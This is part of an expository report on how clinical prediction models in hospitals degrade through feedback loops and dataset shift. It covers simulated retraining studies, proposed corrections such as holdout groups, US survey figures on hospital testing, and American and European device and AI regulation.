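Suppose a model correctly predicts a 20% risk of a complication for each of 100 patients. Its alert prompts doctors to treat them all, which halves the risk, so 10 patients have the complication instead of 20. The model appears to predict twice the true rate, with a calibration intercept of −0.81, although it was right about what would have happened without the alert. Retraining the model on these outcomes, a common remedy for a decline in performance, would make it predict 10%. If doctors treat only patients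 with a predicted risk above 15%, they would treat none of the 100, and the risk would return to 20%.

Liley, Emerson and colleagues (2020), in *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias*, analysed what happens when a hospital keeps retraining in this way. They assumed that each new model fits the latest records perfectly, that nothing else changes, and that a higher predicted risk prompts stronger treatment. Under these assumptions, the predictions eventually either settle on one value or alternate between two. The table illustrates both results with the same 100 patients under two treatment policies. Under the first, doctors fully treat everyone whose predicted risk is above 15%. Under the second, they treat patients in proportion to predicted risk, so the actual risk is 20% minus half the predicted risk.

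| Version of the model | Threshold policy: predicted risk | Threshold policy: actual risk | Proportional policy: predicted risk | Proportional policy: actual risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 10% | 20% | 10% |
| 2 | 10% | 20% | 10% | 15% |
| 3 | 20% | 10% | 15% | 12.5% |
| 4 | 10% | 20% | 12.5% | 13.75% |
| Eventually | alternates | alternates | 13.3% | 13.3% |

Under the proportional policy, the model ends up perfectly calibrated, but patients do worse than under its first version because the lower predictions prompt weaker treatment. Liley and colleagues also found that a better method of fitting the model can worsen its measured performance, so a hospital might reject an improvement.

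Predictions can also help cause the outcomes they predict. Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*, give the example of a hospital that offers ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body, only to patients with at least a 10% chance of survival. A model predicts a 9% chance for a patient with lung failure after a stem-cell transplant, so the patient does not receive ECMO and dies. After more such deaths, a retrained model predicts a 0% chance of survival for these patients, even if ECMO has since improved enough to save them.

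### Simulated retraining in intensive care

In *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools*, Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2022) simulated these effects with the records of 130,000 patients from New York's Mount Sinai hospitals and the Boston hospital that supplied the MIMIC-IV data. They assumed that a given share of correct alerts prevented the outcome, and changed those patients' recorded outcomes accordingly. They divided the Boston admissions into ten periods, trained a model to predict death in one period, simulated its use in the next, and retrained it after each period. They reset the alert threshold each time to catch 90% of deaths.

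When only 5% of correct alerts prevented a death, one round of retraining lowered the AUROC from 0.82 to 0.74 and the specificity from 0.44 to 0.27. The retrained models tended to underestimate risk, as in the worked example. The journal version, *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models in Health Care* (2023), reports that specificity fell by 9% to 39% in relative terms after one retraining.

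These losses are surprisingly large for so few prevented deaths, which another assumption may partly explain. Vaid and colleagues assumed that staff also neglected some patients classified as low-risk, so they changed the outcome to death for 1% of the patients the model had correctly classified that way. Among 1,000 patients with a death rate of 10%, the alerts would prevent four or five deaths, and neglect would add about four. The added deaths would be among patients with low scores, so catching 90% of deaths would require a lower threshold, which would produce many more false alerts.

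The results at higher rates of prevention also suggest that prevented deaths were not the only cause of the damage. Averaged over all rounds of retraining, specificity was 0.60 when alerts had no effect on outcomes, 0.48 when 5% of correct alerts prevented a death, and 0.41 when 50% did. Specificity therefore fell less when the rate rose from 5% to 50% than when it rose from zero to 5%. Vaid and colleagues say that retraining harmed the model even with little or no neglect.

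#### Several models in one hospital

A model can also alter the data used to develop a different model. Vaid and colleagues simulated the use of a kidney injury model at Mount Sinai and then trained a new model to predict death. Of the 1,074 deaths in the training data, 404 had followed a kidney injury within 72 hours. When 5% of the kidney model's correct alerts worked, 18 of those deaths disappeared from the records, and the new model's specificity was 0.58 instead of 0.63. When 50% worked, 185 deaths disappeared and the specificity was 0.54. The AUROC fell by at most 0.03.

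Vaid and colleagues also simulated both models running at once. They assumed that acting on one model's prediction changes the patient's condition enough to make the other model's prediction invalid. Fewer than 1% of each model's 23,053 predictions became invalid when staff acted on 10% of correct alerts, and a quarter to a third did when staff acted on 75%. These counts follow largely from the assumption, since in practice many treatments would leave the other prediction roughly right. They recommend recalculating all of a patient's predictions after any change in treatment.

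### False alarms that become recorded deaths

*Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2020) simulated a self-fulfilling loop with 31,269 intensive care stays in Boston. If a model wrongly predicts that a patient will die, a doctor who trusts it may give only palliative care, and the patient dies. The simulation therefore changed the outcomes of patients with false alarms from survival to death before each model update.

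A random forest trained on the first two years and never updated did worse than one updated every year on accurate records, but better than one updated on records that its own false alarms had altered. A logistic regression's false positive rate kept rising over 50 updates while its AUROC stayed stable. The model still ranked patients in nearly the same order, but the altered records moved the alert threshold, so it flagged more and more patients who would have survived.

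Updating on only the newest data worsened the rise in false positives, while refitting on all data, including records from before deployment, slowed it. After Boston's change of record system, by contrast, refitting on only the previous year's data had protected models. The best training period therefore depends on whether the model or something else caused the shift.

Adam and colleagues call their simulation a worst case. If doctors followed every prediction and the false positive rate were 20%, false alarms would turn 180 of every 900 survivors into deaths and raise the death rate from 10% to 28%, which a hospital would surely notice. The false positive rate rose more slowly when doctors followed only 50% to 90% of the predictions.

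### Harm that raises the AUROC

A model can harm patients without any retraining, and its measured performance may even improve. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a hospital that wants to give palliative radiotherapy to fewer patients with end-stage cancer. The hospital uses a model to choose the patients likely to live longest for treatment, and these patients have slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital withdraws it from the patients who benefit most.

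Suppose that each group has 100 patients and that, with radiotherapy, 60 patients with slow tumours and 40 with fast ones survive for six months. Without radiotherapy, only 20 of those with fast tumours survive that long. The policy of withholding it from them causes 20 additional deaths within six months, but the model's AUROC rises from 0.60 to 0.71 because the two groups' outcomes are further apart.

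Conversely, if nobody received a treatment before and doctors now give it to high-risk patients, a fall in AUROC can mean that the treatment works. Van Amsterdam and colleagues suggest that this might partly explain results such as the first Epic model's low AUROC at Michigan, but they have no data to test it.

They also proved that if a model is well calibrated both before and after deployment, it has not improved treatment, because it either changed nobody's treatment or changed treatment only where that made no difference. Their proofs assume a single yes-or-no input, an unchanged mix of patients, and a hospital that previously treated either everyone or no one. Real models are more complicated, but the example shows that a stable AUROC does not establish that a model is safe.

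### Evidence from real deployments

Direct evidence of these loops in hospitals is scarce. *A Review of Challenges and Opportunities in Machine Learning for Health* (2018) reported that loops that amplify bias had appeared in predictive policing but not yet in healthcare. The later studies described above rely on simulations, proofs and invented cases.

Of Kopanitsa's four unchanged systems, the two that prompted staff to act during a hospital stay came to overestimate risk the most. This may be because the staff's actions changed patients' outcomes, but missing data could have had the same effect.

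Sepsis alerts could raise or lower the number of recorded sepsis cases, because an alert can prompt both the orders that count toward the definition of sepsis and treatment that prevents organ damage. To measure the net effect, a hospital would need to know what would have happened to similar patients without the alert.

### Proposed corrections and their costs

#### Withholding alerts at random

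The most direct way to find out is to withhold the model's output from a random group and retrain on their records. Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues (2022), in *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating*, apply this to a score for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that aspirin can help prevent. Women in the holdout group would receive normal care without a score. A larger group deprives more women of the score, while a smaller one makes the next version less accurate. The total cost is

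total cost = *n* × (cost per patient without a score) + (*N* − *n*) × (cost per patient with a score trained on *n* patients)

where *N* is the number of patients and *n* the number held out. In an invented example with 10,000 women, 5% develop pre-eclampsia without a score, and 3% plus 10/*n* do with one. Holding out 500 women leads to 500 cases, no better than having no score at all. Holding out 2,000 leads to 380, and holding out 4,000 to 395.

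Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues argue that a holdout group can be the more ethical choice, because without one the score becomes inaccurate for everyone. They accept that a holdout group is unsuitable where every patient must have a score. Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, object that withholding a model may put patients at risk once it is part of standard care. Patients who received a score but no treatment cannot replace a randomly chosen holdout group, because doctors had reasons not to treat them.

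A cluster-randomised trial withholds the model from whole wards or hospitals. Both van Amsterdam and colleagues and Balcarcel and colleagues recommend such trials because they measure whether patients benefit, which can't be determined from the model's accuracy. But Balcarcel and colleagues warn that a trial can take years, by which time the model may be out of date.

#### Recording treatments

Vaid and colleagues recommend recording every prediction that staff act on. Developers could then drop those patients before retraining, or add an input that identifies them. Neither method fully restored performance in their simulations. Dropping patients removes many of the cases most useful for training, and models relied too heavily on the added input. In Adam and colleagues' simulation, however, dropping every patient the model had flagged worked almost as well as removing only the false labels.

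Adding treatment as an input can make the predictions worse. Doctors are more likely to treat sicker patients, so a model may associate treatment with high risk and raise its prediction just as the treatment lowers the true risk. Records also seldom show whether a doctor would have given the treatment without the alert.

#### Modelling the risk without treatment

Ansari and colleagues instead estimate how the model would have performed if its alerts had changed nothing. For the PPV, their correction is

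corrected PPV = observed PPV − (model's effect on the overall outcome rate / share of patients with an alert)

Suppose only the 100 patients in the first example had an alert, out of 1,000 patients in total, so the alert rate was 10%. The observed PPV is 10%. The alerts prevented 10 cases, which lowered the overall rate of cases by 1 percentage point. The corrected PPV is 10% + 1%/10% = 20%, the true value.

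To calculate the model's effect, the analyst needs to know how much the treatment lowers the risk and how many more patients receive it because of the alerts. In simulations where the model raised the share of patients treated by 16 percentage points, the uncorrected sensitivity was off by about 40% and the PPV by about 65%, while the corrected figures stayed close to the true values. However, the method fails if doctors choose whom to treat for reasons missing from the records. It also allows only one prediction per patient, which rules out sepsis models that update their scores every 15 minutes.

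Developers can also build a model that predicts each patient's risk with and without a given treatment. According to Balcarcel and colleagues, this ideally uses data from randomised trials, because using ordinary records requires the same assumption about doctors' reasons.

Other recent work tries to detect the loop before correcting it. *Actions Have Consequences* (2026) proposes a test of whether predictions change outcomes. A hospital could repeat this test as conditions change. The review *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) describes a method for distinguishing drift that a model causes from drift with other causes.

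### Records from before the model

A hospital that has never used such a model usually has the data that these corrections are meant to reconstruct, because its past records show what happens to its patients without the alert. The local test that Hellmeier and colleagues prescribe for institutional shift can therefore use data that the model has not influenced. Running the model silently, with its alerts hidden from clinicians, lets the hospital collect more of these data.

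A hospital does not have this advantage if it is replacing an earlier model. All four health systems in Wong and colleagues' study were already using the first Epic model's alerts when they switched to the second. A model for a related outcome can have the same effect, as the simulated kidney model did. The developers may also have trained the new model at hospitals already using an earlier version, in which case its predictions may be too low for a hospital without one.

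Doctors also treat high-risk patients on their own judgement. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues acknowledge that some women in the pre-eclampsia score's development data may have received aspirin in this way. Such data show the risk under usual care. That is the right baseline for an alert that adds to usual care, but it is lower than the risk if patients were left untreated.

If a hospital retrains its model five years after the alerts go live and has no holdout group, it has to choose between records from before the alerts, which predate other changes in care, and recent records, which the model has altered.

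## What hospitals do and what regulators require

Hospitals need staff and data to test and monitor a model, and to repair it they also need the right to change it. Detailed figures on how many hospitals do this work come from the United States, where the American Hospital Association surveys hospitals about their information technology. The association sends the survey to each hospital's chief executive and asks that the person who knows most about the hospital's technology fill it in.

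### How many hospitals use and test models

*Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of two surveys for the US health department. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) reports the results of a third. All three surveys covered non-federal acute care hospitals, and the researchers weighted the answers to account for hospitals that did not reply.

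| Survey year | Hospitals that replied | Response rate | Hospitals using predictive models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 2,547 | 58% | 66% |
| 2024 | 2,253 | 51% | 71% |
| 2025 | 2,351 | 55% | 69% |

The 2025 figure is not comparable with those for 2023 and 2024. For the earlier years, Chang and colleagues counted only models that display their output in the electronic record and left out hospitals that answered "don't know". The 2025 figure includes models outside the record and counts "don't know" as no. The surveys do not show that use fell, even though only 57% of hospitals reported a model integrated with the record in 2025, because the questions had also changed.

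The best-known figures on testing come from Paige Nong and colleagues' *Health Affairs* study of the 2023 survey. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias*, 61% of the hospitals that used models had evaluated them for accuracy on their own data, and 44% for bias. These figures seem to count only hospitals that had tested most or all of their models. In Chang and colleagues' analysis of the same survey, 63% had tested most or all of their models for accuracy, and another 17% some or a few.

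By 2024, more hospitals were testing most of their models, and the survey asked about monitoring for the first time.

| Share of hospitals using models, 2024 | All or most models | Some or few models | Don't know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tested for accuracy | 71% | 11% | 15% |
| Tested for bias | 57% | 17% | 21% |
| Evaluated or monitored after launch | 58% | 20% | 18% |

The three columns appear to share a denominator. If they do, only 3% to 5% of hospitals said they had tested none of their models. At far more hospitals, the person chosen as best informed did not know whether the models had been tested.

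Everson, Nong and Richwine (2025), in *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals*, found that 46.7% of hospitals that used models in 2024 did all three kinds of check for most or all of their models, while 32.6% did none. Their group of hospitals was broader than Chang and colleagues' because it included those whose models ran outside the electronic health record.

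#### What the answers cannot show

The survey asked what share of a hospital's models had "been evaluated using data from your hospital or health system", but not when they were evaluated. The Association of Health Care Journalists' *Hospitals don't always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says* describes these evaluations as tests before deployment, but a hospital that first tested its sepsis alert two years after launch could truthfully give the same answer as one that tested it before launch.

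The survey can also overstate how many hospitals have checked for institutional shift, because the words "or health system" allowed a hospital to answer yes if its parent organisation had tested the model on patients at a different site. The first Epic model performed very differently across the nine hospitals of a single network, so a test at one would have been a poor guide to some of the others.

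The question is also a weak measure of checks for operational shift, because a single evaluation a month after launch counts the same as continuous monitoring. Its examples of accuracy are sensitivity and specificity, so a hospital that had never checked calibration, which often fails first, could still report that it had tested all its models. The answers do not show what the tests found or whether anyone acted on the results, and hospitals might overstate how careful they are.

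The American Hospital Association's *2026 AHA Information Technology IT Survey* (2026) adds a question about whether hospitals have information on how their tools were developed and tested. It also asks whether they routinely use a sepsis algorithm. It still does not ask whether hospitals did their local testing before launching a tool.

#### Differences between hospitals

Among hospitals that used models in 2024, 65% of small ones and 74% of large ones had tested most or all of their models for accuracy. The gap between independent hospitals and members of multi-hospital systems was almost four times as wide.

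| 2024 | Use models | Tested for accuracy | Tested for bias | Monitored after launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent hospitals | 37% | 41% | 31% | 38% |
| Members of a system | 86% | 76% | 62% | 62% |
| Critical access hospitals | 50% | 59% | 47% | 47% |
| All other hospitals | 80% | 74% | 60% | 61% |

Critical access hospitals are small and remote, with fewer than 25 beds by Chang and colleagues' definition. The gap between independent hospitals and system members also widened from 2023 to 2024. The share that tested most models for accuracy rose from 66% to 76% among system members and went from 44% to 41% among independent hospitals. Some of the difference may come from the wording, since only a system member can rely on tests done elsewhere in its system.

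After adjusting for other characteristics, Richwine and colleagues found that hospitals in the top fifth for operating margin were 13 percentage points more likely than others to use predictive models. Nong and colleagues found that hospitals with higher margins, and those that built their own models, tested their models more often. According to Fierce Healthcare, they explain that building and testing a model take similar skills. In McDill (2025), *New study analyzes hospitals' use of AI-assisted predictive tools*, Nong adds that poorer hospitals buy models "off the shelf" that may suit a different population. If so, the hospitals least able to test models would also be the most exposed to institutional shift.

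More money would not entirely solve this, because small hospitals also have few cases. A critical access hospital that admits 500 patients a year, 3% of whom develop sepsis, would need about seven years to collect the 100 cases for a minimal validation study.

### American device rules

Several American agencies share oversight of hospitals' prediction models, as described in *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* (Conteh, Kapucu and colleagues, 2026). The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews medical devices before sale, and by the end of 2025 it had authorised about 1,450 that use AI. Another office of the health department certifies record systems. The agency that runs the public insurers influences hospitals through payment and conditions of participation, and the Federal Trade Commission acts against misleading claims.

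#### Models that escape device review

The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts administrative software, such as billing and scheduling tools, from medical device rules. It also exempts decision support for clinicians if the software does not analyse images or signals and the clinician can independently check the basis for its recommendations. A program that compares a patient's record with a published guideline easily fits this exemption.

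A sepsis alert fits the exemption from device regulation less well, because staff have to act quickly and a score built from dozens of inputs is hard to check. In guidance from September 2022, the FDA listed software that detects sepsis and alerts a clinician as an example of a device. Epic's first sepsis model had by then been on the market for four years. The FDA revised the guidance in January 2026 and became more lenient toward software that offers a single recommendation, but the exemption still depends on whether clinicians can review the reasoning themselves.

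The exemption does not depend on how likely a model is to suffer from dataset shift. A simple score with five visible inputs can be badly miscalibrated at a new hospital, and a clinician will not discover this by reading the inputs.

#### Changes approved in advance

The maker of an authorised device normally needs a new FDA review before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, which discourages frequent retraining. In December 2022, Congress created an alternative, the predetermined change control plan. The maker describes planned changes in its application, and if the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can carry them out without a new review.

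According to the FDA's December 2024 guidance, a plan should have three parts: a description of the changes, a protocol for developing and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. The maker can propose the same changes for all users or different changes for different sites. A hypothetical plan might let the maker recalibrate a sepsis model at each hospital twice a year if it uses at least 200 recent cases and sensitivity on held-out patients stays at or above 60%. The first recalibration at a new hospital would address institutional shift, and later ones operational shift.

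Only the maker can propose or use a plan, and neither is required. A plan also covers only changes the maker anticipated. The example plan would let the maker set a new calibration intercept after a pandemic began, but not add a test for the new virus as an input. Because the plan requires 200 recent cases, it would not help a very small hospital.

#### Performance after sale

In September 2025, the FDA asked for public comment on how to measure the performance of AI devices in actual use. The request created no duties for manufacturers or hospitals. The FDA asked which measures and data sources people use, what should trigger a closer look, and how people respond when performance declines. It listed changes in clinical practice, patient demographics, data inputs and infrastructure as possible causes of a decline. These causes cover much of what this report calls operational shift.

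Hospitals must report deaths and serious injuries that a device may have caused or contributed to, but dataset shift rarely leads to such a report. If a sepsis model's sensitivity falls from 60% to 45%, staff may not notice the change, because the model was already missing many patients with sepsis.

### American transparency rules

The office that certifies record systems regulates models by a different route, which does not depend on whether they are devices. Its rule, known as HTI-1, has applied since January 2025 to companies that sell certified record systems. For each predictive tool that a company supplies with its system, users must be able to see a list of facts about it. The list includes the inputs, the intended use, uses to avoid, and results in test data. Several entries bear directly on dataset shift:

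- how anyone tested the tool on outside data, and the results
- how well it performs on the hospital's own data
- how, and how often, someone monitors its performance
- how, and how often, someone updates it

The first two entries concern institutional shift and the last two concern operational shift. But the health record company can comply without any external or local testing, because it may mark those results as unavailable. The rule requires the company to give the hospital this information but doesn't require the hospital to act on it.

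In December 2025, the office proposed removing these requirements as part of a wider reduction in certification rules. The same month, the health department asked how it could speed up the use of AI in clinical care, and the Federation of American Hospitals (2026) responded on behalf of more than 1,000 hospitals and health systems. Removing the list would most affect hospitals that cannot run their own tests, because they can use it to ask whether a model has worked at similar hospitals.

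### European rules

#### Significant changes to a device

The EU's Medical Device Regulation has no exemption for software whose reasoning a clinician can check. Software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment is generally at least a class IIa device, so an independent organization called a notified body must assess it. The maker must then collect data on the device's performance throughout its life and correct problems. This duty covers operational shift and, in principle, institutional shift, but the maker monitors the product as a whole and need not test it at every hospital that buys it.

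The maker needs the notified body's approval for changes to an approved device that could affect its safety, performance or conditions of use. Some older devices are still sold under certificates issued before the regulation. A "significant change" to the design or purpose of such a device ends the transitional arrangement, and the maker has to certify it under the new rules. Official guidance counts some changes to an algorithm as significant, but not minor corrections of errors. Fine-tuning doesn't clearly fit either category, because it may change all the weights while leaving the algorithm the same.

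Hellmeier and colleagues wrote in 2024 that neither American nor European rules explicitly restricted fine-tuning, but both required validation comparable to the original. They thought fine-tuning within limits might be possible without complete recertification, but asked for clearer guidance on significant changes, particularly in the EU.

#### The AI Act

The AI Act adds duties for "high-risk" systems, which include medical devices that need a notified body's assessment. Sheppard's *Healthy AI*, a law firm's review, explains that the Act applies directly in every member state and that its duties begin at different times. The high-risk duties do not yet apply to medical devices. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment called the Digital Omnibus, in force since July 27, had postponed them. They now begin on December 2, 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of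 their use, such as hiring systems, and on August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

From then on, makers will have to use development data that reflect the geographical and functional setting where they intend the system to be used. This rule most directly addresses institutional shift before a sale, though "setting" could mean European emergency departments in general rather than one hospital. Makers will also need a process for monitoring the system's performance in use. If the system continues to learn after sale, they will have to limit feedback loops in which its outputs distort its later inputs.

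Hospitals will also have to monitor the system according to the maker's instructions, tell the maker about risks, and suspend use if the system may endanger patients. If a hospital controls the input data, it must ensure that they are relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose. A hospital could therefore be at fault if it lets laboratory results stop reaching a model, even if the model is sound.

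The Act also has a provision similar to the American change plans. A substantial modification requires a new assessment, but changes to a system that continues to learn do not count as substantial if the maker defined them in advance and documented them at the first assessment.

The table compares the main rules in both places.

| Rule | Who must act | Institutional shift | Operational shift |
|---|---|---|---|
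| US change control plan | maker, if it chooses to have one | covered if the plan allows changes for each site | covered for changes foreseen in the plan |
| US injury reports | hospital and maker | only after suspected serious harm | only after suspected serious harm |
| US transparency rule (HTI-1) | record company | results of outside and local tests, if any exist | description of monitoring and updates |
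| EU device regulation | maker | covered in general, not hospital by hospital | monitoring throughout the device's life |
| EU AI Act, for devices from August 2028 | maker and hospital | development data must suit the intended setting | both must monitor |

None of these rules requires testing the model on each hospital's own patients before launch, which is the most direct way to find institutional shift. The rules cover operational shift more fully, but mostly through instructions for the maker to monitor it.

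### Who can see a failure and who can repair it

The maker is often poorly placed to monitor the model because it has the code and weights, but the patients' outcomes are in the hospital's records. The hospital also has its staff's complaints. According to Davis and colleagues, maintenance has long relied on such complaints by default, as it did when nurses' reports led Michigan to pause its sepsis alerts.

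A hospital that finds a failure can switch the model off. With the first Epic model it could also change the alert threshold, but Hellmeier and colleagues note that the model allowed little fine-tuning. Even where the software allows further changes, the law can discourage a hospital from making them. Under the EU's device regulation, anyone who modifies a device on the market in a way that may affect its compliance takes on the manufacturer's obligations. European hospitals may build devices for their own use under lighter rules, but only if no equivalent product on the market meets their patients' needs. *From plug-and-play to institution-calibrated radiology AI* recommends local calibration only "when supported and legally permissible".

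Some repairs need no change to the model. If the fault is in the data pipeline, the hospital can often fix it. The hospital can also give staff a table showing what share of its patients with each score later developed sepsis, although a table that guides treatment might raise legal questions. It cannot correct poor ranking of patients by risk, or changed relationships between inputs and outcome, without changing the model.

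A vendor can narrow the gap by building local training into the product, as Epic did with its second model. This makes central monitoring harder, because hundreds of hospitals may then run different versions, and good results from one version are limited evidence about another. Comparing hospitals can still help the vendor find the cause of a decline in performance, which a single hospital cannot do from its own data alone. A simultaneous decline at many hospitals suggests a faulty update or a general change in medicine, while a decline at one suggests a local cause.

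Responsibility for testing models is usually shared within a hospital. In 2024, 74% of the hospitals that used models told Chang and colleagues that more than one group was accountable for evaluating them. Hospitals most often named a dedicated committee (66%) and least often named information technology staff (41%). Sharing responsibility can bring in clinical and technical knowledge, but it may also leave nobody in charge of calling the vendor. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a 2026 scoping review, found that monitoring was more useful when hospitals had linked it to a process for correction and had staff who could interpret the signals.

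Voluntary schemes in the United States now cover some monitoring and error reporting. In June 2026, the Joint Commission, which accredits hospitals, launched a certification for responsible use of AI whose standards include monitoring and validating safety performance (HIT Consultant, 2026). Since August 2026, healthcare providers have also been able to report AI errors to a network run by the patient safety organisation ECRI (Taylor, 2026). Pooled reports could help a small hospital learn of a fault that it has too few patients to detect. Neither scheme gives a hospital access to a vendor's model.

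A hospital can use its purchase contract to get some protections that regulations do not require. Before signing, it can ask for a silent run on its own patients, notice of every update, and a deadline for the vendor to recalibrate or fine-tune the model if performance falls below an agreed level. The hospital has the most bargaining power at this stage, when it is checking for institutional shift and can still decline to buy. By the time operational shift appears, the model is part of daily work, and a hospital whose contract sets no repair deadline can only switch the model off or ask the vendor to fix it.
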